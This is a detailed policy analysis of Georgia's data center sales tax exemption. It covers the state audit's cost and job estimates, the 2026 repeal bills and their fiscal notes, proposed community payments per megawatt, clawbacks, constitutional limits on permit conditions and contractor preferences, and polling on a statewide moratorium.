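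The different definitions explain only part of the gap between the two sets of estimates. Adding local tax at the average rate would raise the audit's 2026 figure from $625 million to about $1.17 billion. Tagami reports that the second exemption will cost the state $144.6 million in 2026, or about $271 million with local tax. With local tax included, the two exemptions total about $1.4 billion, still roughly $1 billion less than the tax expenditure report's figure.

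One possible reason is that many data centers had not filed their annual reports, so Justice and Shepherd had to estimate purchases for some years. The state should be able to resolve the difference by publishing the total exempt purchases for each year, without naming any company.

In addition, Georgia would collect the full $3 billion after repeal only if companies kept buying just as much equipment. If purchases fell by 30%, the same tax rates would bring in about $2.1 billion.

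### What the audit found

Justice and Shepherd estimated how much of Georgia's data center industry would exist without the exemption. They used state records on 34 data centers that had used it or applied for it, plus a nationwide commercial database. They ran a fixed effects regression, which measures changes over time within each place so that lasting advantages such as location don't distort the comparison. They also adjusted for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers.

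The state's 2022 evaluation assumed that the exemption was responsible for 90% of data center activity, based on a Virginia study, because Georgia had too little data of its own. A later evaluation concluded that the exemption was responsible for 30% and that the other 70% would have come anyway.

In 2025 the state gave up $474.2 million and gained about $41.5 million in other taxes from the activity the exemption attracted. That is a return of about 9 cents on the dollar, lower than the 24 cents the Sierra Club cited during the 2024 debate.

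Data centers create few permanent jobs. Justice and Shepherd estimated that all of Georgia's data centers directly employed 1,873 people in 2025, and a facility usually needs fewer than 50 workers. If the exemption attracted 30% of the data centers, it accounts for about 560 of those jobs. Including jobs at suppliers and at businesses where employees spend their pay brings the total to 1,641. Construction accounts for another 8,505 jobs, but those last only while companies keep building.

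The state first credited the exemption with 28,350 construction-related jobs and 5,471 operations jobs, then cut both figures in January 2026 without explaining the error, according to GPB (2026). The corrected figures are 30% of the originals, so the state had evidently credited the exemption with all of the industry's jobs.

The audit also contains the best evidence for keeping the exemption. Justice and Shepherd projected that each dollar of tax given up from 2018 through 2030 would add $2.86 to Georgia's economy, compared with $1.32 if the state collected the dollar and spent it on public services. Most of that $2.86 goes to workers and businesses, though, and very little returns to the state as tax. The exemption supported 10,146 jobs in 2025, slightly fewer than the 10,371 that spending the same money on schools, health care and other services would have supported.

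### If the 70% is wrong

A data center that came only because of the exemption costs the state nothing in lost sales tax, since otherwise there would have been no purchases to tax. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge this, but their cost figure still counts the full $474.2 million. The table below counts only the tax that Georgia would really have collected in 2025:

| Share of activity due to the exemption | Tax really lost | Other state tax gained | Net effect on the state |
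|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $427 million | $14 million | –$413 million |
| 30% (the audit) | $332 million | $42 million | –$290 million |
| 50% | $237 million | $69 million | –$168 million |
| 90% (the 2022 assumption) | $47 million | $125 million | +$77 million |

The state breaks even at about 77%, so the exemption would still lose money for the state even if the audit were off by a wide margin. Under the assumption lawmakers had in 2022, it would have made the state money. These figures leave out local taxes and the cost of any public services the data centers need.

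The effect on the wider economy depends much less on how much data center activity the exemption is responsible for. According to the audit, the exemption adds more to the economy than public spending would if it is responsible for at least 14% of that activity.

Most of the industry would probably have come without the exemption. Companies generally narrow their choices by disaster risk, infrastructure and electricity before they compare tax breaks, and electricity makes up about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating costs. A 2018 W.E. Upjohn Institute study, described in the AJC, estimated that companies given incentives of any kind would have made the same choice without them 75% to 98% of the time.

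But the 30% figure is less certain than it appears. Justice and Shepherd give no margin of error, and they measured data center activity by employment, which they estimated from floor space. A building full of costly AI chips therefore counts about the same as a storage facility of equal size, even though its tax savings are much larger and its owner may be more willing to move to another state for them.

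### The case for keeping it

Supporters argue that Georgia gets the money back through property tax. Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center company Equinix, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the exemption moves the tax from the state to the local level.

In the audit, Justice and Shepherd used four projects around Atlanta to describe a typical three-building complex worth $2.28 billion, including $1.81 billion of equipment. Such a complex pays $27.8 million a year in property tax. The exemption saves it about $135 million in sales tax on the original equipment and about $27 million a year on replacements.

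Kimm's argument works fairly well once the complex is running, since the property tax roughly matches the sales tax waived on new servers. But the sales tax waived on the first purchase equals about five years of property tax. The county would also have collected the property tax without the exemption if the project was among the 70% that would have come anyway. And the host community keeps the property tax, while residents statewide bear the loss of state sales tax.

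Construction jobs give workers a stronger reason to support the exemption. Justice and Shepherd estimated that building data centers directly employed 15,809 people in 2025 and paid them an average of about $78,000 a year. These are good jobs for people without a degree in computing. In 2024, the electrical workers' union joined the industry in opposing a pause in the tax break.

Georgia also has to compete with its neighbors for data centers. AlbanyCEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026) reports that 38 states have data center incentives. Alabama offers tax relief for up to 30 years on projects above $400 million, and the incentives in North Carolina, Tennessee and Mississippi have no end date. In 2009, North Carolina passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million to Apple after the company showed more interest in Virginia. Apple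 chose North Carolina, and Virginia then created its own exemption to attract later projects.

Some competing states are becoming less generous. Florida limited its exemption in 2025 to data centers of at least 100 MW. Virginia kept its exemption in 2026 but added a tax on data centers' electricity use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). If more states cut back, Georgia will risk less by doing the same.

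Existing investors have a separate complaint because they chose Georgia when the law promised an exemption through 2031. Justice and Shepherd warn that sudden changes could discourage companies planning campuses over many years. House Speaker Jon Burns, a Republican, made a similar point in January, telling reporters that "a lot of people have made decisions based on those tax credits" (Rough Draft Atlanta, 2026).

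### Local property tax breaks and schools

Local officials often give up some of the property tax that supporters count on. Usually a development authority takes legal title to the property, which makes it exempt, and leases it to the company, which makes agreed payments that are lower than its normal tax bill. For the audit's typical complex, these deals save the company $5.9 million a year, or about 17% of the $33.6 million it would otherwise owe.

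That average comes from only four projects, and individual deals vary widely. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Georgia agencies gave Microsoft tens of millions of dollars in property tax breaks before the company said in January 2026 that it would stop seeking them. Counties can also lose revenue by undervaluing data centers, as critics have accused Fulton County of doing.

Schools are especially vulnerable to data center tax breaks because they depend heavily on property tax. A watchdog group estimates that the breaks could cost Georgia schools hundreds of millions of dollars (Jacobson, 2026, *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools*). Some technology companies say they look for ways to support students.

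A school district that receives half of the local property tax would get about $14 million a year from the typical complex, and the local tax break would cost it about $3 million. The district comes out well ahead if the tax break brought the project there, but it loses $3 million a year if the company would have come anyway. Justice and Shepherd didn't have enough data to estimate how often local breaks change a company's choice of county.

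The state exemption also costs schools money. Many Georgia districts use a 1% sales tax to pay for buildings and equipment, and that tax would raise about $18 million on $1.81 billion of servers. State lawmakers waived the tax on the servers, so a school board can't choose to collect it.

### House Bill 1192

In 2024, Republican legislative leaders backed a two-year suspension of new exemption certificates after Georgia Power attributed 80% of its additional power needs to data centers, according to Capitol Beat. The bill, House Bill 1192, would also have created a commission on data center energy planning. Justice and Shepherd note that the bill would have raised the wage for a qualifying job from 110% of the county average to at least 150%.

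The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, and the Georgia Chamber of Commerce fought the bill. It passed the Senate with 29 votes, the minimum required, according to the Sierra Club's *Recapping the 2024 Legislative Session* (2024).

Governor Kemp vetoed the bill that May after an intensive lobbying effort, according to ABC News' *Georgia lawmakers vowed to restrain tax breaks*. He said the change would be abrupt and could undermine investment. The suspension would have started on July 1, so a company still choosing a site would have had less than two months' notice. But GlobeSt's *Georgia Legislature Suspends Tax Exemption for Data Centers* (2024) reports that the state would still have issued exemption certificates for contracts signed before that date.

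### The 2026 bills

The audit and the $2.5 billion forecast led lawmakers to reconsider the exemption. They also wanted money for property and income tax cuts (Alston & Bird, *Georgia General Assembly Proposes Bills to Curb Sales Tax Exemptions*, 2026).

Senator Matt Brass, a Republican from Newnan, proposed ending new certificates while letting existing holders keep theirs. Senator Nan Orrock, an Atlanta Democrat, proposed ending the exemption for everyone in January 2027, the same date as in HB 559, the House bill the chapter supported. A later version of Brass's bill closed both exemptions to data centers. The estimates below come from the first fiscal note and two others from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408 (LC 59 0253)* (2026) and *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 410 (LC 59 0344S)* (2026).

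| Bill | Existing certificates | State revenue, fiscal 2028 | State revenue, fiscal 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 410, first version | Last through 2031 | $61–88 million | $389–556 million |
| SB 408 | End January 1, 2027 | $96–137 million | $601–859 million |
| SB 410, later version | End January 1, 2027 | $543–775 million | $601–859 million |

The low figures assume that repeal would cut data center purchases by 30%. The large differences in 2028 come from the second exemption, which could cover 82.4% of data centers' exempt purchases. Under either of the first two bills, companies could switch to that exemption and keep most of their savings until it expired at the end of 2028.

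The chapter's demand has the same weakness if lawmakers read it literally, because it refers to a single sales and use tax exemption. Even closing both exemptions would raise only about $1 billion to $1.5 billion in state and local tax in fiscal 2028, according to the fiscal note, at most half the $3 billion the chapter cites for fiscal 2027. The fiscal notes rely on the audit's lower estimates of purchases, so the unexplained gap in those estimates also matters for the state budget.

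Another Senate bill, *S. B. 436*, would have suspended most new certificates for one year and barred local governments from signing agreements to hide electricity or water use. Senate Bill 476, sponsored by Senator Blake Tillery, a Republican from Vidalia, would have eliminated the data center tax break. It passed the Senate in February, according to *What's happening in Georgia*, an online guide for opponents of data centers. Tillery presented the vote as a choice between the middle class and big corporations.

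The House never took up the Senate's proposals, according to Newsday. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition said they would have signaled that Georgia was "closed for business". Governor-elect Bottoms plans to push for repeal, according to The Atlanta Focal's *Bottoms Pledges Data Center Crackdown as First Major Test* (2026).

### What repeal would do to existing data centers

Lawmakers can generally tax future purchases even if a company already has a certificate, and the later version of SB 410 would have done so. They probably couldn't collect tax on servers that a company bought while the exemption applied, because Georgia's constitution bans retroactive laws.

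For the audit's typical complex, losing the exemption in January 2027 would add about $27 million a year in tax on replacement servers, or $135 million through 2031. If existing certificates remained valid, the complex would owe nothing extra until 2032. Keeping certificates valid for existing data centers statewide would mean giving up the $509 million in tax on their replacement purchases in 2027.

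A repeal bill would also need a rule for companies partway through their seven-year investment period. For example, a company might have spent $150 million toward the $250 million minimum and then canceled the rest because the exemption had ended. The bill would have to specify whether the company still forfeits its bond.

Repealing the exemption would not stop a data center from operating or cancel its building permits. It also would not end local property tax breaks, which come from separate agreements with development authorities.

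Lawmakers could also let the data center exemption expire at the end of 2031. But if they extended the second exemption past 2028, data centers would switch to it, according to a November 2026 state evaluation described by Tagami. The evaluation found that most companies using the second exemption would probably buy the equipment without it.

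## Payments to host communities, jobs and contractors

Repealing the sales tax exemption would return money to the state and to local governments across Georgia. The Sierra Club chapter's last guardrail would direct at least $1 million per megawatt to the community that hosts a data center. It would also penalize broken job promises and reserve construction work for Georgian contractors.

The chapter gives no source for the $1 million, but New York is a likely one. In July 2026, that state's economic development agency proposed a contribution of $1 million per megawatt of expected utility demand, according to *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026), an alert from the law firm Hodgson Russ. By September 15, the recommendation had become "at least" $1 million. *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* (Ward,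 2026) quotes its purpose as helping communities "share equitably in the long-term economic value" of the projects. The chapter used the same figure and much the same words five weeks later.

New York offers its figure as advice to local governments on what to ask for, while the chapter says communities "must" receive the money. New York also presents the payment as a share of the gains rather than compensation for damage, and this difference matters in court.

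### What the payment would come to

A 100 MW data center would owe $100 million. OpenAI's 3,200 MW campus in Effingham County would owe $3.2 billion, which is 16% of the announced $20 billion investment and about $43,000 for each of the county's 75,000 residents.

The demand leaves several terms undefined:

- Timing: the payment could be due once or every year. Fifteen yearly payments from the Effingham campus would total $48 billion.
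- Recipient: a "community" could mean a county, a city, a school district, a development authority or a local charity. A neighboring county that shares the river or breathes the exhaust might get nothing.
- Capacity: a site whose servers draw 100 MW might need 130 MW once cooling is included, which would change the bill by $30 million.
- Investment: the company might try to count its property taxes, or a road that mainly serves its own site.

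New York's outline settles some of this by using expected utility demand as the measure and listing what the money can buy, including sewers, schools, childcare, housing and fire stations.

### What host communities receive now

A community benefits agreement is a binding contract in which a developer promises specific benefits to a local government or a coalition of residents, according to *Powering Progress*, a guide from the environmental research group WRI. *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, compares ten data center agreements that serve this purpose, most of them under other names. Six of them appear below, along with OpenAI's pledge in Effingham.

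| Place | Community payments | Local tax break |
|---|---|---|
| Effingham County, Georgia | $80 million over the project's life | Half off property tax for 15 years |
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million | None in the agreement |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the project's life | 70% rebate for 20 years |
| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station | No equipment tax for five years, then a smaller discount |
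| St. Louis, Missouri | Almost $16 million | None |
| Warrenton, Missouri | About $79 million, mostly over 15 years | 75% off most equipment tax |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None in the agreement |

A Tom's Hardware headline calls the Frederick County deal the "biggest-ever US community benefits package." The chapter's formula would require about 29 times as much from OpenAI in Effingham.

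Some of these payments are much smaller than the tax breaks that come with them. Cedar Rapids expects to rebate about $529 million in property tax to the developer that is paying $18 million into its community fund. The city would have far more to spend if it gave no rebate and received no payment, provided the developer still came. The New Jersey Economic Development Authority's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* adds that Google pays Cedar Rapids roughly $350,000 to $400,000 a year per building, and also receives a tax exemption of about 70%.

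OpenAI's $80 million community pledge in Effingham works out to $25,000 per megawatt, one-fortieth of the chapter's minimum. A person familiar with the talks told The Current that the company had first offered $20 million and raised it shortly before the development authority's vote. The authority expected OpenAI to pay about $870 million in property tax over 15 years at half the normal rate, so the discount is worth about the same amount, nearly 11 times the pledge.

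Effingham has also received a windfall that doesn't quite fit the chapter's formula. The development authority had about $350 million in the bank after selling the site to OpenAI's affiliate, enough to run the county's schools for more than a year, according to The Current (2026). On August 31 the authority agreed to send $21 million to the county and $9 million to the school district, with up to $90 million available over three years. The Effingham Herald's *Effingham Industrial Authority Approves OpenAI Tax Relief, $90M Deal* (2026) reports that the school board planned to use its share to cut its tax rate. The authority also fixed the rate used to calculate OpenAI's payments, so that tax cuts for residents wouldn't reduce those payments.

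OpenAI could argue that the land price benefits the community, and the chapter could answer that the company got 1,440 acres in return. A large payment also doesn't by itself give residents a say in how to spend it, since those who tried to comment at the August meeting were told they couldn't.

### Could developers afford it?

Opponents can argue that a charge this large would amount to a ban. Hodgson Russ says New York's figure is well above what host agreements typically provide, and the chapter would also have developers pay for new power plants, cleaner backup power and sales tax on servers. A developer could avoid all of these costs by building in another state. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that data centers already contribute a great deal, citing Amazon's commitment to pay schools in Marysville, Ohio, more than $15 million a year for 15 years. However, a Marysville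 agreement in the federation's review also exempts each new building from property tax for 15 years.

Supporters can reply that AI companies spend so much on chips that a single payment would add little to their costs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including chips. A payment of $1 billion per gigawatt would add about 2%. At Huang's estimate, the Effingham campus would eventually cost at least $160 billion, and the 16% figure would overstate the burden because the announced $20 billion would cover only part of the equipment.

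The charge would be much harder on a developer that puts up a building and rents out the space. It doesn't own the chips, so if the building costs $10 million per megawatt, the charge adds 10% to its cost. Many Atlanta data centers follow this model.

Whether the payment is yearly matters even more. Spread over 15 years of constant power use, a single payment of $1 million per megawatt adds about $7.60 per megawatt-hour, before interest. Paying the same amount every year adds $114, probably more than the electricity itself costs. A single payment would likely drive away some rental and speculative projects but not the richest AI companies, while a yearly payment would come close to a ban.

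### Which jobs count as promised

Data center jobs pay well, and this is the main point business groups make. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026) puts the pay at more than twice the national average wage. But Georgia's state audit found that few of the jobs are permanent. Hope Knight, who runs New York's economic development agency, told Ward's news service that data centers "are not major local job generators" and used this to justify the community payments.

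A penalty works only if the promise is definite. OpenAI's agreement with the authority commits it to 80 jobs in each of five phases, or 400 in total. County leaders spoke of up to 1,000 permanent jobs, according to Coastal Courier's *OpenAI plans $20B data center in Effingham* (2026), and OpenAI promised "thousands of construction and permanent on-site jobs", which doesn't separate construction jobs from permanent ones. If the campus ended up with 450 permanent workers, OpenAI would have met its commitment with fewer than half the 1,000 jobs residents heard about. The chapter also doesn't say whether a job counts as "local" if the worker commutes from Savannah.

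The Federation of American Scientists says in its summary that none of the ten agreements has binding job requirements, but it describes penalties in three of them. In Warrenton, the developer must create 70 jobs with an average wage of at least $100,000 or make extra payments in place of taxes. El Paso reduces its tax grants if the developer misses a goal of 50 employees. St. Louis uses liquidated damages, a sum the two sides set in advance so that the city doesn't have to prove its losses.

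### Making a promise enforceable

The chapter's enforceability guardrail is a single sentence requiring "actionable penalties" in all agreements. OpenAI's $80 million pledge shows why the chapter wants them, because the pledge isn't in the agreement the authority signed. OpenAI says it will put its commitments into a "Georgia Community Compact" and publish yearly audits, but an audit can only reveal a broken promise, not impose a penalty for it. Informal donations of this kind aren't always legally enforceable, Daniel Metzger of Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law told Spotlight PA (2026).

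At least one Georgia development authority has already written stricter terms. *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), an agreement between Stephens County's development authority and the battery recycler SungEel, has clauses on a jobs goal, a "shortfall percentage", annual reports and "Community Recovery Payments". Such payments are often called clawbacks because the company returns part of a benefit it has already received.

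A simple clawback in Effingham could require OpenAI to repay a share of each year's property tax discount equal to its shortfall in jobs. The discount averages about $58 million a year, so if OpenAI reported 300 jobs in a year when it owed 400, it would repay 25%, or about $14.5 million. That is large enough for a company to take seriously, unlike the $42,500 in fines at Covington. Reinvent Albany's *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a watchdog group's comments on New York's plan, asks for clawbacks when jobs or other benefits fall short.

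Clawbacks work only if the company can pay. OpenAI's side of the Effingham agreement is in the name of an affiliate, Octans GA LLC, and an affiliate may have few assets of its own. A county can protect itself with a guarantee from the parent company, a bond, or a letter of credit, which obliges a bank to pay if the developer doesn't. Lancaster has a letter of credit for its $20 million. Marysville can recover up to three years of taxes if a data center shuts down for more than a year, and it secures that claim with a lien on the property.

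Other agreements are much weaker. The agreement in Pima County, Arizona, lists dollar amounts for several causes but lets the developer decide what to pay. El Paso may inspect the site once a year, escorted by the developer's staff. Marysville's developer can transfer its obligations to certain buyers and end its own liability by giving notice, while Frederick County's agreement binds every later owner of the land.

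Binding contracts can also restrict the government that signs them. Frederick County breaches its contract if it passes a zoning rule that reduces what the developer can build. A Georgia county that signed similar terms might have trouble later adopting the tougher standards the chapter wants. The federation recommends that governments grant tax breaks only if they can renegotiate them after five years.

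Nobody has much experience enforcing the longest-lasting promises. Several officials told the federation they knew of no data center that had closed. In *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million*, Morales (2026) reports that New York advises towns to plan for abandoned sites. Morales also reports an estimate that the state's formula could bring towns more than $9 billion.

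### Permit conditions and impact fees

Georgia would take a legal risk if it required the full $1 million per megawatt as a condition of a building permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987) and *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a condition on a land-use permit must be related to the project's impact and roughly proportionate to it. The Court applied this test to demands for money in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) and to fees set by legislation in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024). It left open whether a fee on a whole class of projects must match each project's impact as closely as a fee set for a single project.

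If a 100 MW data center made a county spend $15 million on roads, water pipes and fire protection, the county could defend a $15 million charge. It would struggle to justify a $100 million charge, especially if the other $85 million went to a museum or childcare. Power demand is also a poor measure of local impact, since two 100 MW sites can differ greatly in traffic, noise and water use.

State law is narrower still. Georgia's Development Impact Fee Act of 1990 lets local governments charge new development for its proportionate share of certain public facilities, such as roads, water and sewer systems, parks, libraries and public safety buildings, but not schools. A county must have a plan for the improvements and generally must refund money it hasn't committed within six years. The legislature could change the act, but the constitutional test would still apply.

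A negotiated contract is safer because the developer agrees to it. Metzger still warned that anti-bribery laws make it difficult for officials to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approval, but said binding agreements can cover benefits connected to a project's potential harms. Michigan lawmakers have proposed withholding site approval until a developer signs such an agreement, according to WilmerHale. Under that proposal, the agreement would look much more like a permit condition.

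Pennsylvania's order calls for local hiring, training and community benefit agreements for projects above 25 MW, and new applicants for the state's equipment tax exemption must comply, according to McGuireWoods. The firm's summary includes no payment per megawatt. States have more freedom to attach conditions to a subsidy than to a permit, because a company can decline the subsidy and still build. The chapter's proposal to repeal Georgia's sales tax exemption would remove this leverage, though local property tax breaks could still provide it.

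The legislature could also tax data centers by the megawatt and share the revenue with host communities, because the Supreme Court said in *Koontz* that its test doesn't cover taxes. The tax would still have to satisfy Georgia's rule that taxes treat similar taxpayers uniformly.

### Georgian contractors

The demand that Georgia contractors build every data center is the part of this guardrail most likely to fail in court. The US Constitution's commerce clause generally prevents states from favoring their own businesses over those of other states. A law that barred an Alabama electrical contractor from a private job in Columbus would openly favor Georgia businesses, and courts almost always strike down such laws. WilmerHale expects developers to challenge data center rules on grounds that include the commerce clause and takings of property.

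The chapter doesn't define a Georgian contractor either. An Atlanta company could bring its crews from Texas, while a Tennessee company might employ hundreds of Georgians. If the goal is jobs for residents, rules on wages, apprenticeships and training would be more effective, and New York's outline includes all three. Developers can also choose to hire local firms, as OpenAI says it will, because the commerce clause limits governments, not private customers.

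Governments have more freedom to favor local workers when they spend their own money. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the Supreme Court let Boston require that residents make up at least half the workforce on city-funded construction projects. A year later, in a Camden, New Jersey, case, the Court held that out-of-state workers can still challenge such rules under a different clause, which protects citizens of one state from unfair treatment in another. A Georgia county would therefore have a better chance of defending a preference for local builders on a fire station it pays for from its community fund than on the data center itself.

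## Who supports the pause and who could enact it

Opposition to data centers is widespread in Georgia, but opponents don't necessarily support a statewide halt. Democrats won the governor's office, the state House and a majority on the PSC in the November 2026 elections. Republicans kept the state Senate, which would have to approve any moratorium law.

### What the polls measured

In its call, the chapter cites a poll by Science for Georgia, a nonprofit that applies scientific research to public questions. The chapter says the poll shows communities are "deeply concerned" about environmental and health impacts, but it gives no percentages, sample size, dates or question wording. Science for Georgia also takes a side in the dispute. Its executive director, Sharma (2026), wrote in an August opinion essay that Georgians deserve protections "before any new data centers are approved".

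The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely voters for the AJC from October 7 to 15, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. *AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) reports that 61% opposed building more data centers in Georgia to serve AI, including 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. Opponents' main concerns were the environment, neighbors' quality of life, and water and electricity use. Mark Woodall, a lobbyist for the chapter, had said in July that Democrats, Republicans and independents "all hate data centers". That overstates Republican opposition, at least to building more of them somewhere in the state.

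Other polls covered data centers near respondents' homes, or a ban or moratorium. The table adds an April AJC poll cited in Bluestein's *How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia’s data center future* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey reported by Capitol Beat, a national poll from Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), and a YouGov survey from Clark, Halsey and Alvarez's *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (2026).

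| Poll | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AJC, October 2026 | Likely Georgia voters | More data centers in Georgia for AI | 61% oppose |
| AJC, April 2026 | Likely Georgia primary voters | A data center in their community | Nearly 53% of Republicans and over 75% of Democrats disapprove |
| University of Pennsylvania, summer 2026 | Americans | New data centers in their area | 61% oppose, up 12 points since spring |
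| Axios, June 2026 | Americans | A data center near their home | 34% oppose, 38% support |
| Axios, June 2026 | Americans | A moratorium on new construction | 49% support, 16% oppose |
| YouGov, March 2026 | 2,187 Americans | A national or state ban | 46% support |

Neither AJC result measures support for a moratorium, because a voter can oppose more data centers and still want each county to decide, or can accept them on certain conditions. Todd Pownall of Dallas, Georgia, told WSB-TV that a large data center had won approval "right behind my house". He said he would be less concerned if developers built data centers away from neighborhoods.

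In the Axios poll, more respondents supported a moratorium than opposed a data center near their home. Axios suggests that many voters are wary of the pace and terms of construction rather than opposed to all data centers. That fits the conditional halt the chapter proposes, but 35% of respondents were neutral or unsure. The poll also doesn't show whether people would support a moratorium with no end date.

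Clark and colleagues first asked about a national ban, which 35% supported. They then asked everyone else about a state ban, which brought total support for either ban to 46%. About 10% of respondents supported a ban but also supported a proposed data center in their own county. The researchers attribute this to confusion, though some people may have wanted an exception for a project they liked.

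The same survey found that Georgians "overwhelmingly" supported a state or national ban. This is the most direct evidence of support for a statewide halt, but it is weak. If the sample matched the country's population, it included only about 70 Georgians, too few for a precise estimate.

Question wording may also explain why two national polls taken within months of each other found local opposition of 34% and 61%. The AJC's October question was specifically about data centers for AI, which might have drawn more opposition than a question about buildings that store medical records and photos.

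### Why about 20 bills failed in 2026

Both Republican-controlled chambers share responsibility for the failure of the 2026 data center bills. The Senate passed a repeal of the tax break and the House passed ratepayer protections, but the two chambers never agreed on either of these major bills. The session ended on April 2 after months of debate, and the Associated Press (2026) wrote that lawmakers "did nothing".

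Georgia Power opposed a bill that would have banned it from passing on the long-term cost of expanding the grid for data centers, according to Capitol Beat. Amendments weakened the bill before it failed. PSC staff had also warned senators against limiting the commission's flexibility.

The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, testified against a bill to regulate the industry. *Pro-data center group launches in Georgia to try to win over critics* (Rocha, 2026) reports that the coalition has hired two lobbyists at the Capitol in recent years, but that state ethics data show no spending on lobbying activity. It is not clear from this record whose opposition to the bills was decisive.

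Republicans disagreed about both taxes and electricity costs. Senators Brass and Tillery wanted to end the tax break, while House Speaker Burns worried about companies that had already invested because of it. Senator Chuck Hufstetler of Rome told Buis (2026), in *The Data Center Question*, that "there's a lot of hidden costs" for consumers and that Georgia Power earns more by building expensive things. Governor Kemp had already vetoed a pause in the tax break and might well have vetoed a full repeal.

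As Hansen writes, Republicans blocked attempts to pause the incentives in each of the past two years, but a Republican sponsored the repeal bill that passed the Senate.

Democrats differed more over how far to go. Romman and Jackson wanted construction pauses of very different lengths, while Orrock focused on ending the tax exemption. Even united behind one bill, they would have needed Republican votes in both chambers. The Georgia Public Policy Foundation says the parties partly agree on a more cautious approach but have "often irreconcilable" philosophies about policy.

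The industry's largest public campaign began after the session. Connected Georgia, a group linked to the Data Center Coalition, started a website in June and released a 30-second advertisement that drew more than 2 million YouTube views in about four weeks. The Georgia Chamber of Commerce formed its own alliance of data center companies, utilities, local leaders and contractors. Neither campaign caused the 2026 bills to fail, but both could influence lawmakers in 2027.

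### The case against a moratorium

A statewide moratorium would stop projects even where residents and local officials want them. Kemp says poor areas are "begging" for data centers (Hallas, 2026, *Kemp warns Lance Bottoms's anti-data center plan is dangerous for Georgia*). He told business leaders in August that "we're not trying to force them where people don't want them". The Georgia Chamber is preparing a toolkit to help interested counties judge whether they have enough power, water and other infrastructure.

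Maine Governor Mills said she would have signed her state's moratorium if it had exempted a data center planned for a former paper mill in Jay. The mill had closed in 2023, the town had struggled to find another use for it, and local officials had approved the data center. A Georgia town with an empty factory could face the same problem under the chapter's proposal, which has no exception for towns that want a data center.

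Rick Jackson, the Republican nominee for governor, said data centers could pay enough property tax to eliminate everyone else's bills in at least 70 of Georgia's 159 counties. The typical complex in the state audit pays $27.8 million a year, which could replace much or all of the property tax in a thinly populated county. But giving 70 counties one complex each would take about $160 billion of investment, eight times what OpenAI has announced for Effingham. Each county would also depend heavily on one taxpayer, and its revenue could fall quickly if the company stopped replacing its servers.

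Effingham's development authority has already profited from selling the Project Camellia site, and supporters say the project will bring millions to rural Georgia, according to WSB-TV's *After giant Georgia data center approval, Warnock pushes for state moratorium* (2026). After the announcement, nearly 1,000 people confronted OpenAI and local officials, so the authority's approval didn't show that residents agreed.

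Supporters of a pause also reply that one county's choice affects other counties. The host county collects the property tax, but Georgia Power customers across the state share the risk of paying for new power plants, and communities downstream share the water. Sharma told Capitol Beat that her group also wants communities to choose for themselves, but only through an open process and with enough power and water. She wants developers to post a bond that would pay to redevelop a site if a project goes bankrupt. A state law could require all of this without a moratorium, but the legislature has not passed such a law so far.

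Construction workers have more immediate reasons to object. By the state audit's estimates, they earn about $1.2 billion a year building data centers, and the electrical workers' union opposed even the 2024 pause in the tax break. Both moratorium bills would have let builders finish projects that already had permits, so most of these jobs wouldn't have disappeared at once. But a crew that finished a building during the pause might have had to look for work in another state. An 18-month halt would harm these workers less than one with no end date.

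Kemp also defends the expansion on national security grounds, describing it as part of a contest with China, "a race we cannot afford to lose". He has called Bottoms's proposed halt "insane". A long halt in the country's busiest construction market could delay AI companies that need capacity soon.

This argument partly conflicts with the warning that developers will go elsewhere. If they can easily build in Alabama or Texas, Georgia loses investment but the country keeps most of the computing capacity. If they can't, the national delay would be larger, but Georgia would have less reason to fear losing them permanently. Some of both harms could occur, because moving a large project takes time.

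Chris Clark, the Georgia Chamber's president, argues that misinformation and outdated information drive much of the opposition. He says data centers use less water than they did a decade ago and are paying for the energy infrastructure that serves them. He also believes much of the current construction is for social media, medical records and bank transactions. A halt on all new data centers could therefore affect services people use every day, whether or not they use AI.

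Critics dispute parts of this account. Georgia's largest announced project is for OpenAI, so AI is a major source of the new demand. A lawyer with the Southern Environmental Law Center has said data centers pay nothing toward new natural gas pipelines. Chris Manganiello of Chattahoochee Riverkeeper points to water use at power plants. In 2023, Plant McDonough, which burns mainly natural gas, withdrew an average of 10 million gallons a day from the Chattahoochee and returned a quarter of it.

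Manganiello blames developers and local leaders for some of the misinformation. When residents can't get answers to basic questions, he told Capitol Beat, "they go out looking to fill the holes". He welcomed the Chamber's promise to share more information before officials approve a project, but questioned whether that would happen.

### What the elections changed

Bottoms will replace Kemp, the most prominent defender of the tax exemption, as governor in January. Democrats also won the state House and will hold three of the five PSC seats. One of those three members, Commissioner-elect Shelia Edwards, has called for a moratorium. "I think it should be longer than a year," she said in WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026). The PSC can't stop construction directly, but Edwards will vote on the power plants and rate rules that affect data centers.

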